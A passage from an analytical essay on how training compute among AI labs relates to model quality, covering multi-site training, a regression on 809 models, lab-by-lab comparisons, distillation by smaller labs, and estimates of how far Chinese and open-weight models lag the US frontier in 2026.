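The smaller labs' combined compute would make little difference to a leader. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts of 5–6 GW each for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026. Ten labs the size of Reflection would have 1.2 GW between them. If a leader with 5.5 GW took over all 1.2 GW, its compute would rise by 22%, a gain of about a month at g = 12.

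It's also doubtful that the leaders would have received the same money. OpenAI and Anthropic already take most of the venture capital invested in American start-ups. Nvidia, which benefits from having more customers for its chips, put $800 million into Reflection, enough to cover about five months of Reflection's rent to SpaceXAI. Reflection could also lose that compute to a richer lab, because after the first three months either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice.

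New labs may slow the leaders more by hiring their staff than by taking computing power from them. Reflection has grown from about 60 people to around 230 in a year. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, who had all done well-known work at Google, launched a company called Discovery Loop, with Google as a founding investor. If a few researchers greatly affect how well a lab uses its chips, losing these four could slow Google more than losing a tenth of a gigawatt of computing capacity.

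### Training one model at several sites

A lab or a joint project doesn't have to put all its chips in one place. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) report in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres. Spreading out the chips would make it easier to find enough electricity for a pooled project that needed 15 GW.

The usual method is data parallelism, in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on a different part of the data. The groups then combine their changes to the parameters so that all copies match before the next step. For a model with 200 billion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange involves about 400 gigabytes. If a step takes ten seconds, each site has to send data at around 320 gigabits per second, which requires very fast dedicated cables.

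Low-communication methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites exchange anything. Kryś and colleagues report that this often reduces the need to synchronise by a factor of up to 500. In the example, the average data rate would fall to about 0.64 gigabits per second, which a good commercial internet connection can handle. However, the copies diverge between exchanges, and the final model tends to get worse as copies are added.

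One slow or broken site can also hold up all the others. Douillard (2026) describes a version from Google DeepMind that divides the chips into separate "islands", which exchange updates without waiting for one another. If one island fails, the rest continue.

Large companies could probably spread a very large training run across many sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* concludes that a 10 GW run across 23 sites is technically feasible. Each site would sit beside an existing gas power plant with spare capacity, and 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable would connect them.

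None of this reduces the number of operations, which under the C = 6ND rule doesn't depend on where the chips are. Two sites with 100,000 chips each can do at most the work of one site with 200,000. Adopting the method doesn't give a small lab more chips, and large labs can adopt it too. Kryś and colleagues expect it to strengthen the leading companies' position by helping them get around limits on electrical power.

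Start-ups such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research hope to train models by combining chips that belong to many separate owners. They have trained models with about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, connected by the ordinary internet. These models did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size. The scale of such training is growing about 20-fold a year, but according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, these projects are unlikely to gather as much compute as a frontier lab this decade. The engineering seems manageable, but too few owners of advanced chips would rather contribute them than rent them to OpenAI or Anthropic.

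### Whether a slower frontier is a loss

People who think AI is advancing too fast may welcome a delay of six to eight months, because it would give researchers more time to make systems safe and governments more time to respond. People with this view would count duplicated experiments and smaller training runs as a benefit of having many labs.

But if competition attracts enough extra money, having many labs makes progress faster, and the same people would then have a reason to prefer fewer. Competition can also push labs to neglect safety to release a model before their rivals. Davidson and Hadshar add that pooling compute could speed up progress now and give the United States a longer lead over China. With that lead, it could slow down when AI became dangerous without being overtaken. They doubt this would work, because China would probably speed up in response, and a government that had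 created a project to win a race might find it politically hard to stop.

They tentatively conclude that a single Western project would do more harm than good, because it would give a small group too much power, with no competing lab able to expose abuses or offer the public an alternative. On that view, several labs would be worth having even if they reached every milestone eight months later than a single project would.

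## Do the labs with the most compute make the best models?

Researchers can test whether compute predicts quality by comparing hundreds of models, or by comparing each lab's chips with the scores of its best models. Comparing models gives far more data, but the largest training runs in such a sample use thousands of times as much compute as the smallest. Among the five American labs with the most compute, the first has less than three times as much as the fifth, so a pattern that holds over the wider range may not predict how those five rank.

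### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured quality by scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and calculated training compute with the rule C = 6ND. Most of the models came from a public leaderboard for open-weight models, where 770 entries shared only 211 base models.

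They then fitted an equation of this form:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

Here y is a model's score, adjusted for lucky guesses. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which is zero at a score of 50%. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%. Doubling compute would raise the same score to 56%.

The period term captures methods that spread through the whole field. The developer term captures whatever makes one company's models consistently better or worse than expected from their compute, such as private data or skilled engineers. The model term captures the remaining variation between models.

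Dividing any of these terms by 0.789 converts it into an equivalent change in log10 compute. The period term rose by 0.692 between the earliest and latest models, and 0.692 / 0.789 = 0.877. Shared improvements in methods therefore had the same effect as using 10^0.877, or about 7.5, times as much compute.

### Two percentages that measure different things

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute and 14–18% of performance differences to the developer. These are shares of different quantities, even though they add up to about 100%.

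The developer's 14–18% is a share of the variation in scores across many models. To calculate it, the researchers added the factors to the regression in every possible order and averaged how much each improved the fit. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation, the developer 14% and shared progress about 7%. The remaining 47% was specific to individual models. Among 122 models from ten major developers, compute's share rose to 45%. The developer's share reached 34% in one of the narrower samples.

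The 80–90% is compute's share of a single top model's score. Mertens and colleagues took the best model from the first period and the best from the last, and split each score into the terms of the equation. Compute contributed 77% of the score for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. These figures describe how the frontier got as high as it did, but not why one frontier model beats another released in the same month.

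From Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, the score rose from 30% to 85%, or 2.5 in log-odds. Greater compute contributed an estimated 2.9, more than the whole improvement. Shared methods added 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while the model term subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected from its compute.

That result relies on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 took 4 × 10^27 FLOP to train, which is eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth as much, compute would still be the dominant factor, but its contribution would fall to about 2.1 and the unexplained shortfall would shrink to 0.5.

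Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without outside estimates of this kind and again concluded that compute mattered most. But the top model in that version was DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese lab, and they put its compute at about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's figure for DeepSeek-R1, which uses the same base model, is 16 times lower. This gap suggests that the researchers counted all of V3's parameters, including those the model doesn't use for a given token. Using Epoch AI's figure with the same coefficient lowers compute's contribution since Llama 2 from 1.5 to about 0.55, less than the 0.7 from shared methods. The check therefore supports their conclusion much less than it appears to.

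### How much efficiency varies

Some major developers were up to 61 times as efficient as the small developers in the sample, with Microsoft and Nvidia the highest. Mertens and colleagues mention that a developer can gain efficiency by distilling a larger model, and the calculation leaves out the compute used to train that model. Part of the 61-fold advantage may therefore come from compute that another developer used.

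The developers that matter most to a race at the frontier are harder to tell apart. The regression implies that OpenAI was about 10 times as efficient as the small developers, Anthropic about 9 times and xAI about 13 times. A change of one standard error would multiply or divide each figure by seven to nine, so they give no real evidence for ranking the three or for thinking that Anthropic had found a method its rivals lacked.

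Efficiency varied almost as much within companies as between them. After allowing for compute, date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. If a typical model scored 50%, those two would score roughly 65% and 35%. Doubling compute adds only six points, so one poor training run could easily cancel the benefit of twice as much compute. But some of the 41-fold spread must come from errors in the compute figures and from models their developers adapted for purposes the test does not measure.

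Better methods made the most difference below the frontier. The compute needed to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold among major developers over the study period, and about 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Mertens and colleagues conclude that proprietary methods matter more for producing small models that need little compute than for extending the frontier. They also think that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute than its rivals.

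### What the regression cannot show about cause

A lab that can afford the largest runs can also afford better data and more experienced researchers. The developer term removes these advantages only if they stay constant, and at a growing company they usually change. Labs also test methods on small models before choosing one to scale up, so their largest runs tend to use their best methods. Both effects would make compute look more powerful than it would be for a lab that only bought more chips.

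Errors in the compute estimates probably have the opposite effect. If the errors are random, they make the measured relationship between compute and scores weaker than it really is and increase the share of the variation attributed to the model term.

Scaling-law experiments are better evidence that compute itself improves models, because only the size of the run changes. But they can't show how a lab with more compute will do against a rival that uses a different method, which is what the regression is meant to estimate.

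Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute such models use while answering. When they included these models, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, though that remained the largest factor. The data end in March 2025, and today's leading models all reason before they answer.

The study also leaves out the compute labs use for experiments. A lab that can run more experiments should find better methods, and the effect of those methods would appear in the developer term. Some of the "secret sauce" may therefore come from compute.

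### Five labs and their best models

Epoch AI has estimated how much compute each of the five labs used for research, training and inference in December 2025. The table compares these estimates with the best score each lab's models released by mid-June 2026 achieved on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Lab | Compute, millions of H100-equivalents (90% range) | Best model | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
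| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Muse Spark | 154.6 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 |

The rankings of the five labs by compute and by model quality are the same except that Google and Anthropic swap places. Their rank correlation is 0.9, where 1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite ones. Of the 120 ways to order five labs, only five match the compute ranking at least this closely.

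A different ranking of the labs' compute reverses this result. *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, a FutureSearch forecast from early that year, ranks Google first in compute, followed by xAI, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. It ranks Anthropic first in model quality, followed by Google, OpenAI, xAI and Meta. The correlation between the two rankings is −0.3. FutureSearch seems to have given weight to companies' total fleets and expansion plans, while Epoch AI tried to count only the compute each lab was using. With only five labs, the counting method can determine whether the correlation is positive or negative.

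Epoch AI's ranking is also uncertain. In May 2026 it put Google DeepMind first. In its newer estimate, Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind used about 46% of Google's working AI chips, but the true share could be between 32% and 67%. Meta's lab might have used between 33% and 81% of the company's chips. The figures for OpenAI and SpaceXAI are more certain because Epoch AI based them largely on company disclosures.

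The capability scores have wide margins of error too. The 90% range for Claude Fable 5 was 158 to 169, and GPT-5.5 Pro's was almost identical. In June, ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, giving Anthropic its first lead on the index since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. In Epoch AI's later table, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3 points.

Leads also change hands quickly. GPT-4 led for about a year after March 2023, but according to Epoch AI's figures, no later model has led for even four months. A lab's rank in a snapshot can therefore depend on when it last released a model. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks far behind in the table because it came out in February, when it was within a point of the best OpenAI and Anthropic models.

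By November 2026 the order at the top had changed again. Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it about a week later. If the other three labs stayed in the same order, placing Anthropic first lowers the correlation with compute to 0.7, and 14 of the 120 possible orders would give a correlation at least that high. That comparison uses compute figures almost a year old, from a period when the labs' capacity was growing several-fold. Epoch AI also changed how it calculates the index on 4 November, according to its *Our latest work*, so scores from before and after may not be comparable. GPT-6 Astra's score was 166 in September and 169 in November.

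Other tests put the models in different orders:

- Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 on the mathematical part of the Epoch index, although Fable 5.1 was ahead on software.
- Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, but found it weak at software engineering.
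- Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on its Intelligence Index, behind Fable 5.2.
- On freelance projects such as architecture and video editing, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives Fable 5 a success rate of 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%, although the last two have nearly equal scores on the Epoch index.

A highly ranked model may still be unable to do a job reliably. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

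### Which labs gained compute

Epoch AI's estimates for two consecutive years show which labs were catching up with OpenAI in compute. The 2024 figures for Google and Meta are especially uncertain.

| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Share of OpenAI's compute, 2024 | Share of OpenAI's compute, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 109% | 91% |
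| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 54% | 68% |
| Meta | 248,000 | 996,000 | 64% | 57% |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 53% | 35% |

Anthropic was the only lab to gain on OpenAI in compute, and it then reached the top of the capability rankings. SpaceXAI lost the most ground in compute and finished last of the five labs in both compute and capability scores. This fits the claim that more compute produces better models, but it is equally possible that Anthropic's success enabled it to get more chips.

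### Anthropic at the top from third place

With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, Anthropic's smaller capacity at the end of 2025 should have put it about two months behind OpenAI. By June, the two were level. Several things could explain this small discrepancy.

Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's compute may be wrong. It relies mainly on the 1.4 GW figure in OpenAI's April memo to investors, which Kim reported, and OpenAI had an interest in how its rival looked. Other evidence doesn't clearly favour a higher figure. Two large Amazon sites probably gave Anthropic between 500,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, on top of what it rented elsewhere, which is consistent with the estimate. But Anthropic spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025. If its capacity was in the same proportion, it had about 730,000 H100-equivalents, which would make its results more surprising.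 Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could also explain the low spending.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, so about 60% of the total went to R&D. OpenAI's share was about half. Applying those shares to the capacity estimates gives Anthropic about 0.72 million H100-equivalents for R&D and OpenAI about 0.87 million, which reduces OpenAI's lead from 46% to 21%. The gap in dollars was much larger, with OpenAI spending around $8 billion on R&D compute to Anthropic's $4.1 billion.

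Anthropic added compute quickly in 2026. It gained about 200,000 H100-equivalents at Amazon's Indiana site in the first half of the year, and more than that by renting Colossus 1 from SpaceX in May. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion over the year, or $12.5 billion a quarter on average, so the gap between the two companies had probably narrowed before Fable 5.2 came out. The added compute explains less about Fable 5, which Anthropic released only a month after it agreed to rent Colossus 1.

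*Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index by producing almost four times as much text as the median system. Each task took 45 minutes and cost $26.54 on average. Part of the model's lead may therefore come from the compute it used on each question, rather than from the size of its training run or Anthropic's total capacity. Comparing models at equal cost per task might give a different ranking.

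Public rankings leave out models that labs use only internally or share with a few partners. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reported on 7 November that a research system had used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a conjecture from 2008. That model could have been Fable 5.2, which came out two days later. OpenAI and Google may also have stronger internal models, so there is no good reason to think that the rankings would follow compute if they included unreleased models.

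**Efficiency.** Even if none of the other explanations applied, Anthropic could have matched OpenAI by getting 46% more from each unit of compute. Mertens and colleagues found that compute efficiency varied 41-fold among models from the same developer, so a 46% advantage would be unremarkable. FutureSearch ranked Anthropic last for compute and data but still picked it to lead at the end of 2026, because it ranked Anthropic first for talent and for automating its own research. The pick looks good so far, but we can't tell from a single forecast whether the reasons behind it were right.

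Anthropic's rise is evidence against the idea that the labs with the most compute always make the best models. It doesn't show that a lab can reach the frontier with little compute, because Anthropic had far more than nearly every other AI developer.

### Grok's large training run

Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and scored 147.1 on the Epoch index in July 2025. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored 150.0 with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a seventh as much. Epoch AI describes both compute figures as speculative, but the errors would have to be very large for the two runs to have used equal compute.

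Grok 4 was disappointing mainly relative to its training compute. Its score matched OpenAI's o3 and was slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so xAI had briefly caught up with the leaders. An exceptionally large training run may have helped xAI do this despite less efficient methods.

How each lab divided its compute could plausibly explain the inefficiency. If chips run at 35% of their peak, training Grok 4 would have occupied all of xAI's capacity at the end of 2024 for about 80 days, while training GPT-5 would have occupied all of OpenAI's for less than six. The final run took a far larger share of xAI's compute, leaving less for experiments that improve a training method. OpenAI had only about twice as much compute in total, but it could have used many times as much on experiments during xAI's main run.

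Grok 4's successors did not keep up. Grok 4.3 Beta, released in April 2026, scored only 1.8 points higher than Grok 4, while the best score on the index had risen by 14 points since Grok 4 came out. SpaceXAI's smaller capacity should have put it about five months behind OpenAI, but at the recent pace of 14 points a year, Grok 4.3 Beta was more than ten months behind GPT-5.5 Pro. SpaceXAI's compute had tripled during 2025, so a shortage of chips can explain only part of the lag.

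Some of the newest chips may have arrived too late to help with Grok 4.3 Beta, because the second phase of SpaceX's Colossus 2 site opened only around the time of the model's release. But SpaceX's decision to rent out Colossus 1 the following month makes a simple chip shortage look less likely. If SpaceX had expected more chips to return its lab to the frontier, it would have had a strong reason to keep them.

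Later Grok models might have closed some of the gap. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* reports success rates of 5% for Grok 4.7 and 4.8% for GPT-6 Astra on 50 professional tax assignments. That difference is far too small to be meaningful, and Claude models succeeded about twice as often.

### From Llama 4 to Muse

Meta's Llama 4 models failed in 2025 even though the company had enough compute to train a leading model. FutureSearch called Llama 4 "a bust". At the end of 2024, Meta's AI lab probably had slightly more compute than Anthropic, including a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training frontier models. Meta trained the largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, on 32,000 H100s but never released it.

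Meta's failure was less severe than the company's size suggests. Meta owned over 700,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, but Epoch AI's central estimate is that Meta's AI lab had only about 250,000. The lab could have had as few as 124,000, which is fewer than Anthropic had. If the central estimate is right, the lab had the same amount of compute as Anthropic, which succeeded, so Meta's failure must have been due to its methods, data or project management.

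Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, did much better. It scored 154.6, about three points below GPT-5.4 Pro, the best model available at the time. At the recent pace of progress, that is a lag of nearly three months, almost exactly what you would expect given Meta's smaller compute. But two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap doubled.

Meta's lab had four times as much compute at the end of 2025 as a year earlier, but OpenAI's compute grew even faster, so Meta's fell from 64% to 57% of OpenAI's. Unless the estimates are far off, Meta must have closed the gap in model quality mainly by using its chips better, perhaps with the help of the researchers it hired from OpenAI and elsewhere.

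The improvement has not yet brought Meta to the top. On Surge AI's tax test, Meta's newer Muse Wonder had a success rate of 6%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra but well behind Claude Fable 5.1, at 9.6%. On the broader Artificial Analysis index, Muse Wonder scored 44 in November 2026, 21 points below Fable 5.2.

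## Can a lab with a tenth of the compute catch up?

Meta's lab had more than half of OpenAI's compute when it recovered from Llama 4. Many other developers have far less. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) combined, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI outspent those two by even more.

A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute can sometimes stay close behind. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train R1, which it released in January 2025. Epoch AI roughly guesses that OpenAI used 4 × 10^25 FLOP for o1, assuming that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added little compute. R1 scored about 139 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models. OpenAI's o1-mini, four months older, scored 137, and the full o1, one month older, scored 143. If DeepSeek had a tenth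 of the leader's compute and used it equally efficiently, it should have been about 11 months behind.

Epoch AI's essay on labs with little compute considers three ways for such a lab to become more efficient: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps that lab more than it helps the leaders.

### Inventing better methods

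DeepSeek has invented several methods that save compute or memory. Multi-head latent attention compresses what a model stores about earlier tokens, so the model needs less memory to handle long texts. Group relative policy optimisation simplifies reinforcement learning by removing the need for a second network to estimate how good an attempt is. Instead, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and the training software compares each attempt with the group's average.

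A lab with few chips has a strong reason to look for ways to save compute. It can also take more risks with an unusual design, because a failed training run costs it far less than one would cost OpenAI.

But the leaders can test more ideas, and some ideas, like the Transformer, become more valuable with scale. They also pay researchers more. Epoch AI puts a junior research scientist's pay at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and at $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still around twice as high after adjusting for living costs. Google and OpenAI developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, although that doesn't prove a smaller lab couldn't have.

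Some Chinese models were expensive to run for their quality in December 2026, which suggests that scarcity had not made Chinese labs much better at saving compute. The Chinese news site Huxiu reports, in *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index at an average cost of $1.01 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. This evidence is indirect, because prices also depend on profit margins and on the chips a company can get.

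DeepSeek also published its two methods, so richer labs can use them too. Epoch AI suspects that invention favours labs with more compute, if it favours either side.

### Copying the leaders' methods

A lab can learn a rival's methods by hiring its staff, listening to gossip or working backwards from what the rival has disclosed. Academic researchers worked backwards from AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. They knew the outline of its design but not its exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. Within seven months they had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. Epoch AI estimates that they used about half as much training compute as DeepMind.

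Reasoning models spread faster. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reproduced o1's approach within about two weeks of the announcement. This is hearsay, but it suggests a rich lab can copy at least as quickly as a poor one. Open-weight models are even easier to copy because anyone can inspect their architecture.

Copying also takes time. Even a lab that understood a new method the day it was released might need three months for the training run, and the leaders would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend most of their R&D compute on experiments, so copying has not let them skip that work.

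To lag the leader by less than 11 months, a lab with a tenth of the compute has to be more efficient than the leader. Perfect copying would only make it equally efficient, which the 11-month lag already assumes.

### Distillation

Distillation can help a poorer lab catch up. In the original technique, a smaller "student" model learns from the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token. Outsiders usually can't see those probabilities, so they collect the teacher's written answers and train the student on them instead. The student then learns from worked solutions produced by a model that the leading lab used a great deal of compute to train.

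DeepSeek published several models made in this way. It used R1's outputs to train versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table shows the scores on AIME (competition mathematics), MATH (generally easier mathematics problems) and GPQA (difficult science questions).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
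| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7B model uses about a fifth as many parameters per token as R1, so its pre-training would have taken about a fifth of the compute if both had seen the same number of tokens. The 7B model reached 95% of R1's score on MATH but only about 70% on the two harder tests. The smallest model's GPQA score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions.

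Distillation itself takes very little compute. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. One pass through them with the 32B model takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP by the 6ND rule, roughly 1/5,000 of R1's training compute. But the student model has to be capable before distillation, and most of its training compute goes into getting it to that point.

Other evidence suggests a several-fold saving from distillation. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the saving from distillation in that example. The speed of OpenAI's mini models suggests they may be several times smaller than the models they were distilled from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.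 Mini models do worse on some other tests, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) of distilling Claude. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each averaged 10,000 tokens, that would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek needed for its distilled Qwen models.

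Leading labs also benefit from distillation, which they use to make cheaper models from their own large ones. But only a follower can learn from a model stronger than its own. Epoch AI therefore thinks distillation helps poorer labs more, and guesses with low confidence that it shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold but doesn't close it.

Suppose distillation makes a lab three to four times as efficient as the leader. A tenfold gap in compute then shrinks to a 2.5- to 3.3-fold gap in effective compute. With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, the lab would be about four to six months behind, which is close to most estimates of the Chinese lag in mid-2026.

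Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, provides a rough check. It took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scored 148 on the Epoch index, according to Epoch AI's data on open-weight models. Less than six months earlier, GPT-5 had scored 150 with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 11 times as much. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of three to ten each year, ordinary progress over that period explains a saving of 1.7 to 3 times, which leaves a factor of about four to seven unexplained. Distillation could account for it, but so could Moonshot's own inventions, the two-point difference in scores or an error in the speculative figure for GPT-5.

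### Why distillation cannot put a lab in front

Training a model on a stronger model's answers teaches it to do what the stronger model can already do. The lab that is catching up also has to wait until the leader gives outsiders access to the stronger model, and the leader may keep its best model for itself or a few customers. Anthropic, for example, first shared Mythos with selected partners. By the time the other lab has caught up with a released model, the leader may have finished the next one.

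A lab can go further by adding its own reinforcement learning, which needs no teacher model and can put it ahead in particular skills. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparison of how well models build web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But reinforcement learning requires compute and suitable training tasks, and the leaders have more of both.

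tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, distinguish between homegrown Chinese capabilities and those that come from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other routes. They ask what would happen to the gap if American labs slowed down. A lab that relied heavily on distillation would soon run out of better teachers, so its past rate of progress would be a poor guide to whether it could overtake them.

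In autumn 2026, attempts to prevent distillation began to show how much Chinese labs depend on it. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, but delayed it and instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the matter who said that better safeguards at American labs were partly responsible for the delay.

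After OpenAI and Anthropic blocked Moonshot from distilling their models, it began distilling Google and Meta models instead, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Safeguards at two labs can therefore force a follower to distill weaker models, but they don't stop distillation.

### How far behind Chinese and open-weight models are

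In 2026 some observers concluded that China had caught up. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". After Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. In October the state newspaper China Daily reported a gap of around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

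A small percentage difference in scores can still represent months of progress. Several groups have estimated the lag in time:

- Epoch AI compared open-weight models with the closed frontier.
- CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports.
- Britain's AI Security Institute assessed open models, according to The Decoder.
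- scaling01 placed Kimi K3 on two different indexes.
- Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, gave an overall judgement of the same model.

| Models | Basis | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, average from January 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 |
| Open models | British institute's analysis | 4–7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI's combined measure | About 8 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |
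| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4–5.3 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Mowshowitz's judgement | At least 4, probably 6 |

Chinese and open-weight models overlap heavily but are not the same group. Alibaba, for example, keeps its best models closed, and a few American companies release open weights.

Kimi K3 looks so much closer on the Artificial Analysis index because of the choice of tests. By scaling01's count, 58% of that index in July was agent tasks and short programming problems, which labs can train for directly. Kimi K3 still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. British and American government testers also found it well below the frontier at cyberattack tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

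The evidence up to July suggests the lag was shrinking. Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, so Kimi K3 was closer than usual. The British institute had put the lag for open models at six to ten months at the start of 2025. scaling01's trend lines on the Artificial Analysis index showed Chinese models overtaking American ones in 2027. But scaling01 suspected that American labs were holding back much stronger models, and that the apparent catch-up would disappear once the labs released them.

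The gap did widen that autumn. On 8 December, Huxiu found only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models in the top ten of the Artificial Analysis index. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was 12th with 47 points, 18 behind Claude Fable 5.2. The gap was only four points in January, but that figure isn't directly comparable because Artificial Analysis has since given more weight to private questions and complex agent tasks. The more recent change is clearer. The gap grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

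On the Epoch index, Kimi K3 was about level with the American frontier of February or early March 2026. Judged by Kimi K3 alone, China was nine or ten months behind by early December, but MiniMax-M4 now ranks higher, so the true lag is probably somewhat shorter. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns of a gap of up to nine months.

Each month of lag also means a larger gap in capability when the frontier moves faster. The best score on the Epoch index rose by about ten points between June and November 2026, after adjusting for the change in how Epoch AI calculates the index. At the earlier rate of 14 points a year, it would have risen by about six.

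### Export controls and rented chips

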